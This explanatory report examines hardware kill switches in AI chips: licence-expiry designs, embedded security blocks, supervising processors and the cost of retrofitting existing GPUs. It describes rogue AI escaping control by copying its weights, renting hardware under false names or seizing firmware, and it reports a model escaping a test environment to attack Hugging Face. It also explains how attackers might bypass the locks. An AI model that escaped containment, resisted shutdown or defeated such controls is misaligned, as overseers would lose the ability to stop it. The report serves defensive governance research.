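# Hardware kill switches in GPUs as an emergency stop for dangerous AI: feasibility, cost and global enforcement

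## What a GPU kill switch is and when it would be used

A GPU kill switch is a function inside an AI chip that lets someone other than the chip's user disable it. The shutdown may be reversible or permanent. So far the idea exists mostly in research papers. Its advocates want it as an emergency stop. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and became dangerous, an authority would shut down the chips running it.

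Engineers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images, which takes many small calculations at the same time. Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, need the same kind of arithmetic, and researchers began training them on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A trained network, or model, is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, the chips pass huge amounts of text or images through the model and adjust those numbers a little each time. Afterwards they run the finished model, often in many copies at once, to answer questions or carry out tasks. Google's TPUs and other AI accelerators do the same work and count as GPUs for the purposes of a kill switch.

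No single chip has the memory or speed to train a large model, so developers link thousands together. In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a public summary of the same research published in February 2024, co-lead author Haydn Belfield described AI supercomputers as tens of thousands of networked chips in data centres often the size of several football fields. By then, the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months since 2010. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so an escaped model could run on much less hardware than developers used to train it.

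A small number of companies design, make and operate most AI chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* names NVIDIA, AMD and Intel as makers of AI chips. NVIDIA and AMD own no factories and send their designs to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Other firms assemble the chips into servers, which data-centre operators buy in bulk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental of computing power outside China in 2024. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through hardware on this concentration. Unlike data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can copy, chips have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered.

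### What counts as a kill switch

Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems. People debating AI have borrowed the idea, but they use the term "kill switch" very loosely. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the term to anything that rapidly interrupts an AI system's operation or restricts the activities behind an incident. That can mean disconnecting one chip, cutting off a data centre, blocking a network address or closing a customer's access to a model.

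A GPU kill switch is built into the chip, so it stays there wherever the chip goes, even after a change of owner, and the user does not control it. NVIDIA's *No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware*, a post that argues against such switches, contrasts them with remote wipe on a smartphone, which is an optional software feature under the user's control.

The GPU kill switch design with the most technical work behind it stops a chip by withholding permission to run, rather than by sending a stop signal. The chip needs an operating licence, a digitally signed message that permits a limited amount of work. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, the licence acts as a temporary password, and once the chip has done the permitted work, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. To stop the chip, the authority issues no more licences.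 Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) prefers this design because nobody can reliably deliver an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. The drawback is that every chip must keep receiving permission in normal times too.

Three other measures often go by the same name or turn up in the same argument.

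Location verification uses the travel time of signed messages to estimate where a chip is. It can reveal that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but it doesn't stop the chip from computing. The proposed US Chip Security Act concerns this kind of check, and its supporters insist that the act doesn't require a kill switch.

Export controls are legal limits on who may buy a chip. They apply at sale or shipment and have no effect on a chip that smugglers have already moved. A kill switch based on expiring licences would let a government enforce its export rules long after the sale. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposed licences for this purpose and suggested that manufacturers might then be able to sell to customers whom the rules otherwise exclude.

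The third is a software stop button for one AI system, which is what most politicians now mean by a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Companies have begun to build these controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's procedure, in which an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A software stop works only if the company still controls the machines on which the agent runs.

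NVIDIA's Sentry, launched in September 2026, is the hardest case to classify because it is hardware and the press called it a kill switch. It runs on a separate processor between an agent and its model, and NVIDIA (2026) claims that it contains threats in milliseconds. But it quarantines only a single agent, enforces limits set by the organisation that deployed that agent, and leaves the GPUs running for everyone else. In *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, Lacsina (2026) acknowledges that Sentry is not a universal off switch.

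### Before the danger or after it

A kill switch is a reactive measure, used only after someone has noticed a danger and decided to act. Most other proposals for controlling AI through chips are preventive, and Sastry and colleagues describe two. A compute cap would limit how fast a chip can communicate with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could assemble a cluster big enough to train a very capable model. A shared "start switch" would let a large training run begin only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them.

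Preventive measures require judging which models will be dangerous before those models exist, and they burden every large project, including harmless ones. They also do little about a model that seemed safe in training but turned out to be dangerous. The main appeal of a reactive switch is that it doesn't interfere with ordinary work before an emergency. The drawback is that it acts only after the dangerous model exists. By then the model may have been running for some time, and its weights can be copied to another disk without a GPU.

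Expiring licences blur the distinction between a kill switch and a permit system for AI development, since the same hardware can serve as either. It is a kill switch if the authority renews every licence automatically except in an emergency, and a permit system if the authority first asks what the chips are for. The chip's owner cannot be sure that the authority's policy will stay the same. Petrie's 2025 design does not cover how to make authorisation decisions, though he mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible decision-makers.

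### The rogue AI scenario

Stopping an AI system in a known building is not hard. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that it could be "trivially easy" to pull the plug or block the internet connection. A switch in every GPU is meant for cases where those measures would not work. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts against its operators' intentions and that they can no longer stop by ordinary means, could copy its model to other computers by renting GPUs under false names or breaking into machines that have them. Many copies could soon be running under many owners in several countries, and shutting down one site would leave the others running.

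In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. The incident made the risk less abstract to legislators, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed two days after the disclosure. The incident is evidence that a model can escape containment and attack outsiders, but it is weaker evidence for a switch in the chip. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, a software stop could have been enough. A GPU kill switch is meant for a scenario in which the model also sets itself up on hardware that its developer cannot reach.

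What a kill switch would have to do depends heavily on how far a dangerous AI has spread. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper about cutting off electricity, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider a shutdown most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that the authorities can identify. Even then, they doubt that US officials could act quickly within the law. Cutting grid power may also not be enough, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. A switch in the chip would work despite backup power, but the authorities would still have to find the machines. If they did not know which GPUs the AI was using, they would have to either keep looking or stop many that were doing other work.

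In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) plan for the most extreme case, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is a hypothetical system far more capable than people at most tasks. They assume it could be on every processor, graphics card, router, camera and thumb drive in the world. They point out that switching off the power does not remove it, because it restarts from its stored files when the power returns. A GPU kill switch has the same limitation, because it halts computation but leaves the files in place.

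Petrie also considers an emergency in which no AI has escaped. A leading laboratory might discover that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can design biological weapons. Every organisation using that method would then have to stop at short notice, including those that would rather not. The opponents in this case would be people, and Petrie tests his design against human attackers, either a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more or, in the harder case, a state. Much of the engineering work on chip licences also grew out of worries about theft and smuggling, and it covers less thoroughly the case of an AI trying to keep its own chips running.

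### Where the idea came from

Earlier proposals put the off switch in the AI's own software. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy objected that such a switch would do little against a system that can rewrite software or run as a copy elsewhere, and proposed putting it in the surrounding hardware. Their "Kill ASI" switch would reset all computing devices on a signal sent worldwide by radio or over the internet. A device would also reset itself if it stopped receiving a regular all-clear message. Every country would require the switch on new devices, owners would retrofit older ones where possible, and governments could destroy the rest in an emergency. The aim was to clean the devices and return them in working order, so this was not yet a switch for disabling chips. The proposal was more a statement of principles than a design, and requiring every country to accept the same component was an enormous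 political demand.

Two proposals from early 2024 narrowed the idea. In January the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed a chip that, as Axios describes it, would need valid authorisation to run. In February Sastry and colleagues proposed a form of remote enforcement for high-end data-centre chips, leaving out consumer devices. In their version, a small co-processor on the chip holds a signed certificate, which a regulator renews periodically and the chip's producer administers. If the certificate expires or is illegitimate, the chip stops or loses performance. They called such enforcement "highly speculative", thought it might be justified only where the expected harm was extremely high, and warned that criminals or a misaligned AI could use the switch to attack the computing infrastructure. The nineteen authors did not all agree on which of the paper's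 proposals would be desirable.

Petrie published his more concrete firmware design two months later, and a version built into the circuit itself in September 2025. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, returned to the stop signal. In its design, a trusted outside monitor sends a trigger, and a hardware module disables or throttles the computation. This suits an operator who knows where the machines are and can reach them, a less demanding situation than the one Petrie designed for.

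The broadest recognition so far came from a conference in Singapore in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research priorities that emerged. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, all in a personal capacity. The priorities include hardware mechanisms that could block or halt unauthorised jobs. The document notes that these might help to verify international agreements and that engineering remains the main barrier. It lists off-switches separately and describes different difficulties: AI systems run in many places at once, something has to take over critical tasks such as driving when they stop, and a system may act to prevent its own shutdown. The document covers only research priorities,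 which is far short of an agreement to install anything, and it excludes policy research.

A GPU kill switch could work as an emergency stop only if someone can build one that neither the chip's owner nor the AI running on it can bypass. It would have to cover practically every chip that could host a dangerous model, including those already in use, at a cost someone is willing to pay. It would also have to take effect before the AI had done its damage or found somewhere else to run. Chips from a handful of companies end up in data centres all over the world, so any plan would also have to identify which of those companies and which governments would need to agree, and what would persuade them to.

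## How a chip could be made to stop working

A kill switch needs a trigger and a mechanism that then keeps the chip from computing. The trigger can be an order to stop or the end of a permission to run. The effect on the chip can range from a temporary slowdown to physical destruction.

### Stop command or expiring permission

With a stop command, the chip runs normally until an authority sends it a signed order to shut down. The chip has to receive the order, confirm that it is genuine and carry it out. Anyone who wants the chip to keep running can block the order by unplugging a network cable. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, many leading AI developers want to isolate machines from outside networks to improve their security. Some may have done so already, so a stop command could also miss chips whose owners aren't trying to evade it.

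A deadman's switch stops the chip when messages cease, so blocking them hastens the shutdown. To keep an unauthorised chip running, its owner has to forge a permission or defeat the mechanism inside the chip, and both are much harder than cutting a cable. Petrie therefore prefers this design for hidden or offline chips. The authority does not need to know that a particular chip is still running.

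The drawback of a deadman's switch is that an accidental loss of connection to the authority can also stop the chips, one after another, as their licences expire, whereas chips that stop only on command would keep working. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore the connection or, at worst, to carry new licences to the data centre on a storage device. But a chip with a three-day licence could also keep running for up to three days after the authority decided to stop it.

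Every licence length involves this trade-off. A designer could reduce it by building in both triggers, with a stop command for chips that can still be reached and licence expiry for the rest, but this would give an outsider a second way to shut down working chips.

### Offline licensing

Petrie based his April 2024 firmware design on offline licensing, an idea he credits to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) and to Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. "Offline" means the chip needs no live connection to the authority. Its owner can request a licence through a website or by email and then load it onto the machine.

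Besides the licence, such a system needs a meter to count the chip's work and a throttle to slow or stop the chip when the permitted amount runs out. A meter could count, for example, hours, electricity, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. Petrie chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's operations. All AI chips can count them, they closely track running time, and a chip with several clocks could compare the readings to detect tampering. His sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is about six to twelve days of continuous use at one to two billion cycles a second.

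In this design, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for a new licence when the chip starts up or its allowance runs out. The licence must carry the chip's identity number and a valid digital signature from the regulator. Its serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used, so that nobody can load the same one twice. The amount of work it permits must also make sense, which rules out a negative number, for example. If the licence passes these checks, the firmware records the serial number, adds the permitted cycles to the allowance and lets the chip run. Otherwise the chip returns an error message and does no computing.

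The design relies on protections that many chips already have. The chip must accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, reject older versions that lack the licence check, and have some memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. NVIDIA's public documentation suggests that its H100, a data-centre GPU, meets all three conditions. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought the change would probably be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because a licence check does not have to detect what kind of work the chip is doing, as those restrictions did.

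The protected memory is a serious constraint on an emergency stop. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of the right kind. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 bits could take a new licence only about every 18 days over a five-year life. That would probably be often enough for export control, but very slow for halting a dangerous AI.

Owners could also save up licences and keep running their chips long after the authority had stopped issuing new ones. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the authority issue new licences only after the chip sends signed evidence that it has used its old ones. He also sketched a variant for chips without suitable memory, which would generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence issued for that number. This exchange is the central step in his later hardware design.

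In RAND's version, a GPU whose licence expired would keep running at 1% of its computing performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). RAND compares the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip. Intel On Demand shows that a chipmaker can build licence checks into ordinary products and sell them, but it is much weaker evidence of whether such a check would hold against a government or a criminal project determined to break it.

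Slowing GPUs to 1% of their normal speed also wouldn't completely stop them. On paper, 100,000 throttled GPUs would still match the computing power of 1,000 at full speed. That is far too little for the largest training runs, but it could be enough to run many copies of a finished model.

Disabling only some smuggled chips still helps export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that need periodic authorisation from the company providing the computing power and that lock themselves if someone tampers with them. Its stated aim is to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and it does not claim perfect security. An emergency stop has to meet a higher standard, because a rogue AI could keep running on whatever chips still worked. Firmware also controls the whole chip through a single check, so an attacker who bypasses that check unlocks all of it.

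### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 embedded off-switch moves the check from firmware into the chip's own circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Each copy is a small security block in charge of some function that the chip cannot do without. Every block goes through the same steps independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so the function it controls does not work.
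2. The block generates a long random number, called a nonce. Other circuitry on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce. The licence is useless for any other.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. The factory builds this key into the circuit itself, so nobody can later substitute their own.
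5. If the signature is genuine, the block raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation it then performs lowers the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

Each block's function can be very simple, such as addition. Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. A large calculation depends on huge numbers of such steps, and if some fail, the result is wrong. Because almost any essential step can be used for this, designers can put the blocks in parts of the chip where a small delay matters least.

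The nonce prevents old licences from being reused. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion earlier licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be around 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. It also removes much of the stockpiling problem, since nobody can obtain a licence before the block has generated the nonce for it. An owner could still try to build up a large allowance by requesting more licences than it needed, but the authority would see those requests, and the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

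Neither the owner nor the network that carries these messages has to be trustworthy, because they can delay or lose a licence but cannot make one. In the main design, someone who examined a block under a microscope would find only the public key, which does not help anyone forge a signature.

A skilled attacker with the right equipment might disable a single block of this kind, just as they might disable a single firmware check. Petrie argues for using thousands because an attacker would then have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the functions they control, whereas attackers in computer security usually need to find only one gap. To unlock 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, a secret project would have to disable most of 100 million blocks. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

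However, having many blocks only helps against attacks that target them one at a time. A flaw in their shared design or a stolen signing key would compromise all of them at once. Petrie proposes guarding against design flaws by mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, each based on different assumptions.

One design would omit the random number generator, whose reliability is difficult to verify. The chip would instead combine its identity number with a counter and permanently mark one bit of memory for each licence. Daily licences over five years would need about 2,000 bits. Another design would use a secret key shared by the chip and the authority, in case quantum computers one day break common public-key methods, but the chip would then contain a secret worth stealing.

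The most unusual kind uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authority a copy. Each nonce picks out 50 of those bits, and a valid licence must contain them. Petrie assumes monthly licences, plus some for restarts, or about 100 over five years. Together they would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An eavesdropper who had recorded every licence would then know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next one. With a one-second delay for each attempt, trying all of the roughly 33 million combinations would take about a year.

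In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. Officials could not review that many requests individually, so software would have to renew the licences automatically. In an emergency, someone would shut the chips down by stopping the renewals. Petrie also identifies two other problems. Each request sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, and operators of isolated data centres might fear that this would carry stolen data. A faulty block could also stop a chip that is authorised to run.

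### A supervising processor

In *Interim Report* (August 2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a different arrangement called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and applies a set of rules to its work, and a secure enclosure protects the equipment from physical tampering.

*Memo* (2024), a shorter description of flexHEG from the same month, sets two requirements. Bypassing the checks should make the device permanently unusable, and the people in charge should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. One rule could require an unexpired operating licence, which would make the system a kill switch. Another could limit the total computation in a training run.

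*Memo* also lists a rule that would encrypt a model so that it ran only on approved chips with the same protection. A simple off-switch would not stop a rogue AI that had copied its files to an ordinary GPU outside the system, but encrypted files would be useless there. The rule would have to be in force before the escape, and it would not cover models that developers had already stored without encryption.

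A guarantee processor that only measures power use can report suspicious activity but can't stop the AI chip. In another version, instructions must pass through the guarantee processor before they can load into the AI chip, so the processor can withhold them. The AI chip's speed may then depend on how quickly the guarantee processor can handle everything going in and out. Ansari notes that the published work had not yet addressed this possible slowdown.

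Ansari compares the two designs with a cheaper one that would reuse the performance counters already in GPUs. Petrie's scattered blocks provide redundancy, but no single protective boundary surrounds them. FlexHEG is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. The counters would be the easiest to attack, because engineers designed them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. Ansari would use the counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and would use FlexHEG to check international agreements.

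A rogue AI fits neither of those situations very well. The operator may be cooperating fully while the AI tries to take control of the firmware, so counters that firmware can access would be a poor choice even domestically. An enclosure matters less if the AI has no one to handle the hardware for it. This case calls for a check that software on the chip cannot change, and Petrie's blocks provide one because their essential parts are fixed circuits.

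### From a slowdown to a destroyed chip

Throttling is the mildest response. It can slow the whole chip or restrict a single capability, such as moving data to and from memory. Researchers at Princeton used a GPU simulator to test which cuts in the chip's memory system would reduce performance most effectively, and found that shared memory banks, small fast stores used by many parts of the GPU, were a good target. They then designed a circuit that can make banks unavailable while the chip is running. Throttling is easy to undo and could let some essential work continue, but it also leaves the dangerous system running more slowly instead of stopping it.

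A lock stops computation completely until a new licence opens it. Petrie's firmware and embedded designs both work this way. A mistaken shutdown wastes time and perhaps loses work, but it leaves the hardware undamaged, so an authority might be willing to act on weaker evidence than it would need before destroying the chips. The disadvantage is that anyone who gains control of the signing key, by theft or by a change of government, can turn all the chips back on.

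A GPU could be designed to need a secret key to start, and the kill switch would delete that key. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys this way. The chip could be restored only if the manufacturer had kept a copy of the key and the chip had a secure way to accept it. If the deleted key also protected the model's files, that copy of the model would become unreadable too, but copies stored elsewhere would be unaffected.

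Ansari describes a version of flexHEG that would permanently disable the chip by burning out microscopic fuses if its sensors detected an intrusion. The chip would look intact, but no licence could reactivate it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also mentions deleting calibration values that the chip needs to communicate with other components.

The most extreme option is to physically destroy the silicon. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, argued that this gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys. An opponent with enough time can study an intact chip in a laboratory and may recover its design or secrets. The speaker reported that, in trials on a GPU, some attempts destroyed the chip and others failed. Any real product would need safety testing and permits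 for handling and transport.

That argument is about protecting secrets, and it is much weaker as an argument about stopping an AI, because blowing a chip's fuses stops it from computing just as shattering it does. Shattering the chip makes repair even less likely, but it looks like a poor choice for an emergency stop because it adds a hazard to every data centre that installs the mechanism.

These designs also reserve permanent damage for tampering. Sensors around the chip detect an intrusion and trigger the damage immediately, without an outside order. An expired licence only locks or slows the chip, and the threat of damage protects that lock. A switch that destroyed chips whenever their licences expired would be far harsher, because an owner could lose a whole data centre to a long network failure.

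The sensors have a version of the deadman's problem too, because they need electricity. An attacker could wait for the battery to run out and then open the enclosure. *Memo* suggests batteries, a power supply during shipping, or a fail-safe that permanently disables the device if power runs out. The fail-safe could disable a working GPU whose battery ran out in a warehouse.

### What exists so far

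In a review of research from 2022 to 2026, Ansari rated off-switches built into the hardware as "requires R&D" as of April 2026, meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. This is the third of four levels on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", which Ansari used to rate 20 hardware mechanisms for controlling AI. The ratings reflect published work, so they would miss anything a chipmaker had built in private. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

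An off-switch that works for cooperative owners is much closer to being ready than one that works everywhere. Ansari rates licence checks "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research, if they build on security features that companies already sell. The rating drops to "requires R&D" if the checks have to withstand a hostile government that physically holds the chips.

In August 2024, flexHEG's designers believed that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but progress has been slower than they hoped. Developers have since built a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. This is a start on the monitoring half of the system, but a device that measures power from outside the chip cannot stop it. Ansari quotes the designers as confident that some variant is feasible, though they expected early versions to compromise on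 security and thought that a high standard of physical protection could take several years.

Several of the other parts exist separately. Intel has sold licensed chip functions, the H100 appears to have the security features that Petrie's firmware needs, and the Princeton researchers have evaluated a circuit for throttling. Petrie's security blocks would use standard components. Fitting all this into a fast commercial GPU and showing that it withstands attack is harder, and requires the cooperation of the companies that design the chips.

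Remote disablement means that an authority shuts down chips in the field by declining to renew their licences. Ansari rates it "requires R&D" technically, like the off-switch it depends on, and "speculative" politically, because many governments would not accept another country's power to disable their chips. Requiring several independent countries to agree would spread that power, but the idea was still only a concept. With a deadman's switch, chips stop unless their licences are renewed, so if every signatory had to approve each licence, one government could halt everyone's chips by failing to reply.

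## Adding the switch to GPUs already in use

Petrie's security blocks have to be part of a chip's design, so they can't be added to the millions of GPUs that companies have already bought. Some of those GPUs could get a licence check through a firmware update. Others would need extra hardware in the server around them, and the rest could only be replaced.

### The size of the installed base

Chipmakers don't publish full sales figures, so the best counts are estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts the five largest designers' shipments at roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025 in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). NVIDIA's chips made up about half of that number and over 66% of the combined computing power. Google shipped the second-largest number, mostly for its own data centres.

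Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor guide to computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these figures, converts each model into H100-equivalents by comparing its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of NVIDIA's H100. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, and NVIDIA's older A100 as roughly a third of one. By coincidence, the total sold by the end of 2025 was also about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running by then, assuming chips take about three months to install.

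Epoch AI's list of chip units and average prices by model adds up to about $304 billion, or roughly $15,000 a chip. The list has no price for Amazon's oldest chips and covers only part of the last quarter of 2025. Later figures from Epoch AI put spending in that whole quarter at about $60 billion, some $41 billion more than the list includes, so buyers probably paid around $345 billion for all the chips sold by the end of 2025. As a check, the list values NVIDIA's chips from February 2022 to October 2025 at $241 billion, while the company reported about $264 billion of computing revenue for that period, according to Epoch AI. None of these figures includes the full cost of servers and buildings.

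The estimates for NVIDIA are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed shipments of its Hopper and Blackwell generations. Those for Amazon, which cover about 3.5 million chips, a sixth of the total, are the least reliable and depend mostly on indirect evidence. Epoch AI warns against taking its ranges for Huawei's 1.25 million chips too literally. Most other ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The database omits smaller designers and does not subtract retired chips.

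These totals are well out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grows as much over 2026, the total will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by December. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it supplies to Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or a tenth of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025. The costs below are for the 20 million chips sold by then, because the published breakdown by model stops at 2025.

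The database covers only dedicated AI chips, not the graphics cards in gaming computers and laptops. There are far more of these cards, but each has much less computing power and memory than a data-centre chip. The calculations below assume 200 million consumer cards, a round number for illustration. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

### What a finished chip can still take

Petrie's security blocks cannot be added to a finished chip. A factory builds a chip's transistors and wiring in layers, with features smaller than a virus, and then packages the silicon with its memory. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so adding 10,000 blocks would mean fitting up to 400 million transistors among circuits that are already in place. Laboratories can edit individual circuits on a finished chip with focused ion beams, but the features of the most advanced chips are too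 small for most of these tools. Petrie counts this as a protection against attackers.

A firmware update is the obvious place to start because it changes no circuits. The H100 appears to have the security features that Petrie's 2024 firmware design needs. Assuming NVIDIA's other Hopper chips and its newer Blackwell chips have them too, an update could reach about 8.5 million of the chips that Epoch AI lists, or 40% of the chips and about 60% of their computing power. Ansari notes that the H100's performance counters already track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. Extra logic could compare these measurements with a licensed maximum.

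Google and Amazon account for another 9 million chips. It is less clear whether those chips have suitable protected memory and can reject old firmware, because Petrie assessed the H100. If they do, the update could be quick, since each company designs its own chips and runs many of them in its own data centres. Huawei would have to write and sign the licence check for its chips itself, because a chip that accepts only its manufacturer's signed firmware will reject an update from a foreign government.

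A firmware lock gives weaker assurance than thousands of separate circuits, even on a chip with all the right features. An attacker can disturb the chip's voltage or fire a laser at it to try to make it skip a security check. Petrie considers such attacks unreliable, but a firmware lock may have only one check to skip. The manufacturer, or anyone who stole its signing key, could also remove the lock in a later update.

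The chip's owner also has to install the update, and can refuse to, since a chip with old firmware keeps working as before. A government could require the update by law, and a manufacturer could withhold support from chips without it. Both measures would work on a large cloud company but hardly at all on a smuggler. A firmware retrofit is therefore mostly a measure for owners who are willing to cooperate. It still has some value against a rogue AI, which may be running in a data centre whose owner wants it stopped.

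If the firmware can't be changed safely, engineers could put the licence check in the server instead of the chip. A sealed controller would cut the power to the chips, or the network links between them, whenever it had no valid licence. Someone with access to the building could bypass the controller or move the chips to another server. An AI with no human help couldn't do either, so this approach would work better against a rogue AI than against a smuggler. A tamper-resistant enclosure around the chips and the controller would make physical bypassing harder, but the owner would have to pay to rebuild much of the server.

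The remaining chips have neither suitable firmware nor a server worth modifying. They would include many older data-centre chips and possibly a large share of consumer cards. These chips would have to be replaced or left permanently without a switch.

### What a retrofit would cost

The cost of a retrofit can be written as

total cost = number of chips × (parts + labour + lost computing time) + cost of finding the chips

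Nobody has carried out a retrofit like this, so most of the inputs are assumptions. The cost of an hour of lost computing time, however, can be estimated from the price of a chip. A $15,000 chip that runs continuously for four years costs about 43 cents an hour. Doubling this to allow for servers and buildings gives 86 cents, which is rounded up to $1 in the calculation.

Updating the firmware in a data centre would cost $22 per chip, assuming two hours offline ($2), $5 of staff time and $15 for replacements. The replacement figure assumes that one chip in a thousand fails during the update. Adding a controller to the server would cost $348 per chip, assuming $200 of parts, $100 of labour and two days offline ($48).

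For consumer cards, the model assumes that owners would install the update themselves. It includes $2 a card for customer support and 40 cents a card for replacing the one in a thousand that fails, at an assumed price of $400. Adding a part to a home computer would cost $50 for the part and $50 for someone to fit it. The model counts lost time as zero because an idle gaming card costs its owner very little.

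| | Firmware update | New part in the server or computer | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million data-centre chips | $0.4 billion | $7 billion | $300 billion |
| 200 million consumer cards | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| All GPUs | $0.9 billion | $27 billion | $380 billion |

The firmware column gives minimum costs, because it assumes that every chip can take the update and that every owner installs it. The costs also depend heavily on the failure rate. If one data-centre chip in a hundred failed instead of one in a thousand, the total for data-centre chips would rise from $0.4 billion to about $3 billion, almost all of it for replacements. A cautious company would test the update on a few machines first, which costs little but takes time.

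Even so, money is not the main obstacle to retrofitting data-centre chips. Putting a controller in every server would cost around 2% as much as replacing the chips, and the assumptions would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion. By contrast, adding a $50 part to a $400 consumer card would cost $100 with labour, a quarter of the card's price, and the work would have to be repeated on 200 million cards that each contribute little computing power. A firmware update is the only one of the three options that looks at all practical for consumer cards, and it would have no effect on cards whose owners ignored it.

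The table leaves out the cost of finding the chips, which varies widely by owner and is close to zero for the biggest ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Smuggled chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. At a guessed cost of $1,000 per H100-equivalent, finding 660,000 would cost $660 million, more than the firmware update for all 20 million data-centre chips. Some would probably stay hidden however much was spent. Trade records can show that chips have gone missing, but not where they are now. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded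 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI.

Replacing every data-centre chip would also use up a lot of factory output. Epoch AI estimates that designers sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have since grown 2.5-fold, to nearly 10 million, replacing the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would take about half a year of the world's production and add no computing power. The replacements would also need a working switch, and no chip with one is on sale.

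### How quickly new chips would outnumber old ones

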